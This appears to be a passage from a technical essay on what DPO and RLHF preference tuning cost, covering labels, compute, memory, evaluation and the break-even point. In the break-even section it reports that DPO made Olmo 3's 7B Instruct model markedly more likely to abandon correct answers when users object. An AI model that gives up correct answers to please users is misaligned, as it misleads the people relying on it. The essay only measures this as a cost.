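For a small team using DPO, engineers usually cost far more than preference labels. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues report, 10,000 AI-made preference judgments cost about $11. The team also has to pay to generate the answers that the AI judge compares, train and test several versions of the model, and fix whatever got worse.

### The price of a preference label

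The $11 is probably too low. Raghavendra and colleagues give GPT-4o's price as $2.50 per million tokens, so their $0.0011 per judgment covers 440 tokens. Their instructions to the judge are longer than that, so the real price was higher unless they had a discount. The figure also seems to leave out the cost of generating the answers, which the team did by running a Llama checkpoint.

Banerjee and colleagues include the cost of both generating answers with an 8-billion-parameter model and judging them with a 32-billion-parameter model. At commercial rates, each finished preference pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization.

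AI labels can cost more than this. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labeling what a text praises or criticizes. At about 10,000 tokens per example, labeling cost at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model and about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. Labels from three crowdworkers cost £0.41 per example in total, or about £0.14 each, so a label from GPT-5.2 Pro cost more than one from a person. Comparing two long answers could easily take 10,000 tokens too.

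Prices for human comparisons vary even more. Raghavendra and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who paid $0.67 per comparison through Google Cloud's annotation service. The reward-model paper *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the price of its human-labeled pairs at $0.10 to $0.70 each and the labeling time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples.

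Leading developers rarely disclose what they pay annotators, and expert prices are especially hard to find, but one can estimate them from the time a comparison takes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Each comparison would therefore cost $2.33 at $20 an hour or $11.64 at $100 an hour, before any agency fee.

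| Source of the judgment | Per pair | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, judgment only | $0.0011 | $11 |
| Open models, answers and judgment | $0.0102–0.0194 | $102–194 |
| Expensive AI model, 10,000 tokens each | $0.36 | $3,600 |
| Skywork's trained annotators | $0.10–0.70 | $1,000–7,000 |
| Google Cloud's annotation service | $0.67 | $6,700 |
| Estimate from the earlier crowdworker project | $1.30–1.55 | $13,000–15,500 |
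| Seven minutes of work at $20 an hour | $2.33 | $23,300 |
| Seven minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour | $11.64 | $116,400 |

A team that pays for seven minutes of careful reading can get more than one judgment from it. In the text-spans study, annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked, which took only 36 more seconds. The researchers made an extra pair from each disliked passage, averaging 10.4 pairs per comparison. At $100 an hour, that lowers the price to about $1.22 per pair. But the extra pairs all come from the same two answers, so they probably teach the model less than ten separate comparisons would.

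The number of labels varies as much as the price. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and most comparisons had only one labeler to save money. If each ranking took ten minutes and contractors earned $20 an hour, the labor cost about $110,000. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2, which would cost at least $670,000 at Google Cloud's price.

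### Training compute and memory

A preference pair takes more computation than a demonstration of the same length. The usual rule of thumb is that updating a model on some text takes three times as much computation as running the model on it. If running the model on one answer takes 1 unit, an SFT example takes 3 units. A DPO pair has two answers, and the team must update the model and run the frozen SFT checkpoint on each, so the pair takes 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 units. If the team stores the checkpoint's probabilities, later runs can reuse them and take 6 units per pair. In the LoRA experiments described earlier, DPO took about four times as long as SFT.

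Preference tuning is still cheap at this scale. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour. That is $0.000175 per example, although the paper gives $0.00001, apparently because of an arithmetic error. If DPO takes four times as long, a run on 10,000 pairs costs about $7.

DPO needs extra memory for the frozen checkpoint. Feng and Pilanci count this among its main drawbacks, along with a learning rate about ten times smaller than SFT's, which slows training. How much the extra copy matters depends on how the team trains. In ordinary full fine-tuning, a weight in training takes about 16 bytes, for the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer's records, while a frozen weight takes only 2. For an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the memory for the text being processed, this comes to:

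| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The model | None | 128 GB |
| DPO | The model | SFT checkpoint | 144 GB |
| PPO, with all models the same size | The model and the value model | SFT checkpoint and reward model | 288 GB |

DPO needs an eighth more memory than SFT, while PPO needs more than twice as much as SFT. With LoRA, DPO needs almost no extra memory, because switching off the small set of added weights recovers the SFT checkpoint, so there is no need to store a separate copy.

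A smaller reward model reduces the memory PPO needs. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger one could be unstable. The value model started from the reward model, so it was small too. By the same arithmetic, PPO needed only about 16% more memory than SFT.

Olmo 3 shows what the stages cost for a larger model. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model in about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, at a cost of $2.75 million if an H100 costs $2 an hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. The table converts their run times to dollars at the same price:

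| Training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, four learning rates | 36,864 | $74,000 |
| DPO, each run in the learning-rate sweep | up to 1,152 | up to $2,300 |
| The additional reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 | 112,896 | $226,000 |

DPO was cheap here partly because it used only 200,000 preference pairs, while SFT made two passes over about 2.25 million examples. Ettinger and colleagues don't say how many DPO runs they did, but even sixteen at once, enough to fill the cluster, would have cost no more than $37,000.

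DPO occupied the cluster for longer than these GPU-hours account for. The sweep needed about 18 hours, but crashes and other instability stretched the stage over several days. Post-training took nine days, of which SFT took about two and reinforcement learning about five, leaving about two for DPO. Reserving the whole cluster for two days costs $98,000. A team that has reserved a cluster and can't use it for anything else pays that full amount, while one that rents GPUs by the hour pays closer to the cost of the GPU-hours alone.

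### What online generation adds

RLHF takes more computation than DPO because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. OpenAI used 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train its largest SFT model and 60 to train InstructGPT with PPO. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second, sustained for a day. RLHF took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but under 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

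Counting calculations understates how much GPU time generation takes. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must fetch the model's weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle. Ettinger and colleagues used about 41% to 43% of their GPUs' arithmetic capacity in pretraining. In a test of generation for reinforcement learning, they used about 1%, even after improvements that more than tripled the speed.

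Training the 32-billion-parameter model used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for answers. The reasoning answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so the wait would be much shorter when training a model to write short chat replies. Generation would cost about the same with a reward model trained on preference pairs.

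Rebuilding the software cut the reinforcement learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Think model from about 15 days to 6, with similar results when the team repeated the run. A team new to RLHF therefore either pays engineers to build an efficient system or pays for the GPU time that an inefficient one wastes.

### Engineering, evaluation and repairs

DPO needs far less engineering than RLHF, but it still takes work to set up. The Olmo 3 team moved SFT to a new codebase, where it ran eight times faster. That codebase didn't yet support DPO, so the team had to maintain two training systems. The team also had to search for a good learning rate and dataset size.

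Each run in such a search needs testing. Ettinger and colleagues spent 10% to 20% of their compute budget on evaluation while developing the 7-billion-parameter model, a high share because reasoning models write long answers to every test question. They also read answers to a set of informal test prompts before choosing a checkpoint.

Confirming a modest gain with human raters can take hundreds of comparisons. If the tuned model's true win rate is 55%, a test needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Those comparisons cost about $520 at $0.67 each, or about $1,800 if each takes seven minutes at $20 an hour. If the true win rate is 60%, about 200 comparisons are enough.

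Repairs are harder to budget for. Mixing in SFT steps is cheap, but if the tuned model abandons correct answers too easily in testing, the team may have to generate new pairs with different models, then train and test again. With AI-made pairs, each repeat takes perhaps $100 in data and a few days of someone's time.

### The break-even condition

To weigh these costs against the gains, suppose the model will give *N* answers before the team replaces it. Let *w* be the tuned model's win rate against the SFT checkpoint, with ties counted as half a win. The share of answers that tuning improves, minus the share it makes worse, is then 2*w* − 1. This net share is 46% for InstructGPT's win rate of about 73%, and 14% for a win rate of 57%.

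Let *a* be what a better answer is worth to the team, *h* the added share of answers that do some harm the judges didn't count, *L* the average loss from each of these, and *C* the full cost of the stage. The stage pays for itself if

$$N\,\big[\,a(2w-1) - hL\,\big] > C$$

The stage will recover any fixed cost with enough users if the bracket is positive. If it is negative, the stage loses money, and each additional user increases the loss.

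The stage also has to beat the same sum spent on SFT data:

$$a(2w_{\text{pref}}-1) - h_{\text{pref}}L \;>\; a(2w_{\text{SFT}}-1) - h_{\text{SFT}}L$$

Both win rates compare a model with the current SFT checkpoint. The subscript "pref" stands for the model after preference tuning, and "SFT" for the model after *C* dollars of further SFT. The number of answers and the cost are the same on both sides, so they cancel.

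These formulas make the crude assumption that a win and a loss matter equally, and they only work if the judges' preferences roughly match the users'. But using them requires a team to write down numbers it might otherwise leave vague, particularly for harm.

DPO made Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model 19.1 percentage points more likely to give up correct answers when users object. If users wrongly object to 2% of answers, the added harm *h* is 2% of 19.1%, or about 0.38%. If a better answer saves an employee about ten seconds, worth roughly $0.05, and each abandoned correct answer costs $1, a 57% win rate produces a gain of $0.0070 per answer and a harm of $0.0038, which cancels more than half of the gain. The harm would cancel the entire gain if each abandoned answer cost more than about $1.80.

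The next three cases use this condition with a cautious win rate of 57%. The costs are:

| | AI labels | Human labels | Five rounds of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and labels | $100 | $6,800 | $1.5 million |
| Training | $80 | $80 | $1.1 million |
| Evaluation | $520 | $520 | $0.3 million |
| Staff | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8 million |
| **Total** | **$8,700** | **$15,400** | **$10.9 million** |

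### A small team with 10,000 AI-labeled pairs

The team has an 8-billion-parameter SFT model for internal company use. The team pays $0.0102 for each finished pair, trains twelve versions with LoRA at $7 each, and confirms the result with 780 human comparisons at $0.67 each. One engineer works on this for two weeks at $100 an hour.

With the gain and harm from the example above, the net benefit is about $0.0032 per answer, so the stage breaks even after about 2.7 million answers. That would take about nine months at 10,000 answers a day, but more than seven years at 1,000 a day, by which time the team will surely have replaced the model.

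If the labels cost $110 instead of $11, the break-even point would move by only about 1%. Engineering time matters far more. A team that already has DPO running and needs only two days of engineering would break even after about 720,000 answers, or ten weeks at 10,000 a day.

Further SFT is a strong alternative to preference tuning because the team already has the pipeline. At Raghavendra and colleagues' price, 10,000 new AI-written answers cost $23, and rerunning SFT might take a day. The team should try this first, particularly if it has fewer than about 1,000 demonstrations, because SFT alone did best in that range in the fixed-budget experiments. If more good demonstrations no longer improve the model, as happened with Olmo 3, the preference stage only has to be worth its own cost, not beat further SFT.

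### The same team with human labels

At $0.67 each, 10,000 human labels cost $6,700. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, so a team of that size would need about a month to produce that many.

The labels now make up over 40% of the total, and the break-even point rises to about 4.8 million answers. But the team could get AI labels for $11, so the relevant comparison is with those. At 10,000 answers a day for a year, with a better answer still worth $0.05, human labels would have to raise the win rate by about 1.8 percentage points more than AI labels to recover their extra cost, for example to 58.8% instead of 57%. They could also justify that cost by reducing harm.

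A gain of 1.8 points is plausible when an AI judge predicts users' preferences poorly, for instance because it favors long answers and users in a hurry want short ones. The team can check this by paying $335 for people to judge 500 pairs and comparing their choices with the AI judge's. If the AI judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other (about 73% of the time for InstructGPT's labelers), buying the other 9,500 human labels is hard to justify.

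The time per comparison could change the answer completely. If the questions are so hard that a $100-an-hour expert needs seven minutes for each comparison, the labels cost $116,400. To break even, they would have to raise the win rate by about 32 points more than AI labels do, and no small team should expect a gain that large. A small team could still pay experts to judge a few hundred answers as a test set, or to mark good and bad passages so that each session yields several pairs.

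The case for buying comparisons instead of demonstrations is also weaker with human labels than with AI labels. Raghavendra and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example, so $6,700 would buy 6,700 to 13,400 of them. In their experiments, comparisons were still the better purchase at such prices once a team had done some SFT. The estimate dates from 2021, and a long, carefully written answer surely costs more than a dollar, which would strengthen the case for comparisons.

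### A large developer running repeated RLHF

The developer runs five rounds of RLHF in a year, each with 200,000 new human comparisons. At $1.50 each, the million comparisons cost $1.5 million. The $226,000 cost of Olmo 3.1's additional reinforcement learning serves as a stand-in for the training cost of one round, though a much larger model would cost more. Evaluation takes 20% of the compute budget, and 20 people work on the project at $400,000 each.

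The model gives 100 million answers a day, but a better answer is worth only half a cent to the developer because most users of a consumer chatbot pay little or nothing. If preference tuning adds no harm, the whole program breaks even at a win rate of about 53%. At 57%, it would return about $25.6 million a year, compared with its cost of $10.9 million.

If a better answer were worth only a tenth of a cent, however, the win rate would have to reach about 65% to break even. The value of a better answer is the developer's most important financial assumption, and it is uncertain because nobody can easily tell how many subscriptions depend on slightly better answers.

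The harm is no easier to estimate. At a win rate of 57%, the surplus after costs is about $0.0004 per answer, so an added harm that costs $1 would cancel it out if it occurred in one answer out of 2,500. Ordinary tests can easily miss a harm this rare. If the SFT checkpoint causes it in 0.04% of answers and RLHF doubles that to 0.08%, the developer would have to check about 59,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Tests aimed at the situations where the harm is likely need far fewer answers, but someone has to think of the harm beforehand to design them.

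Success in early rounds doesn't justify later ones, so the developer should apply the condition to each round separately. A round costs about $2.2 million, and if its benefit lasts a year, the new model has to win about 50.6% of comparisons with the previous round's model to break even. Detecting an advantage that small takes about 54,000 human comparisons, which cost around $82,000. That is little compared with the cost of the round, and human comparisons are much safer to rely on than the reward model's score.

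It is hard to judge from prices alone whether more SFT would be a better use of the money. $10.9 million would buy between 11 and 22 million human-written answers at $0.50 to $1.00 each, several times as many as in Olmo 3's whole SFT dataset. A strong model would probably stop improving long before it had used them all. To test this option, the developer can train a copy of the SFT checkpoint on a modest amount of new supervised data during the first round, then compare it with the RLHF model before paying for the other four rounds.
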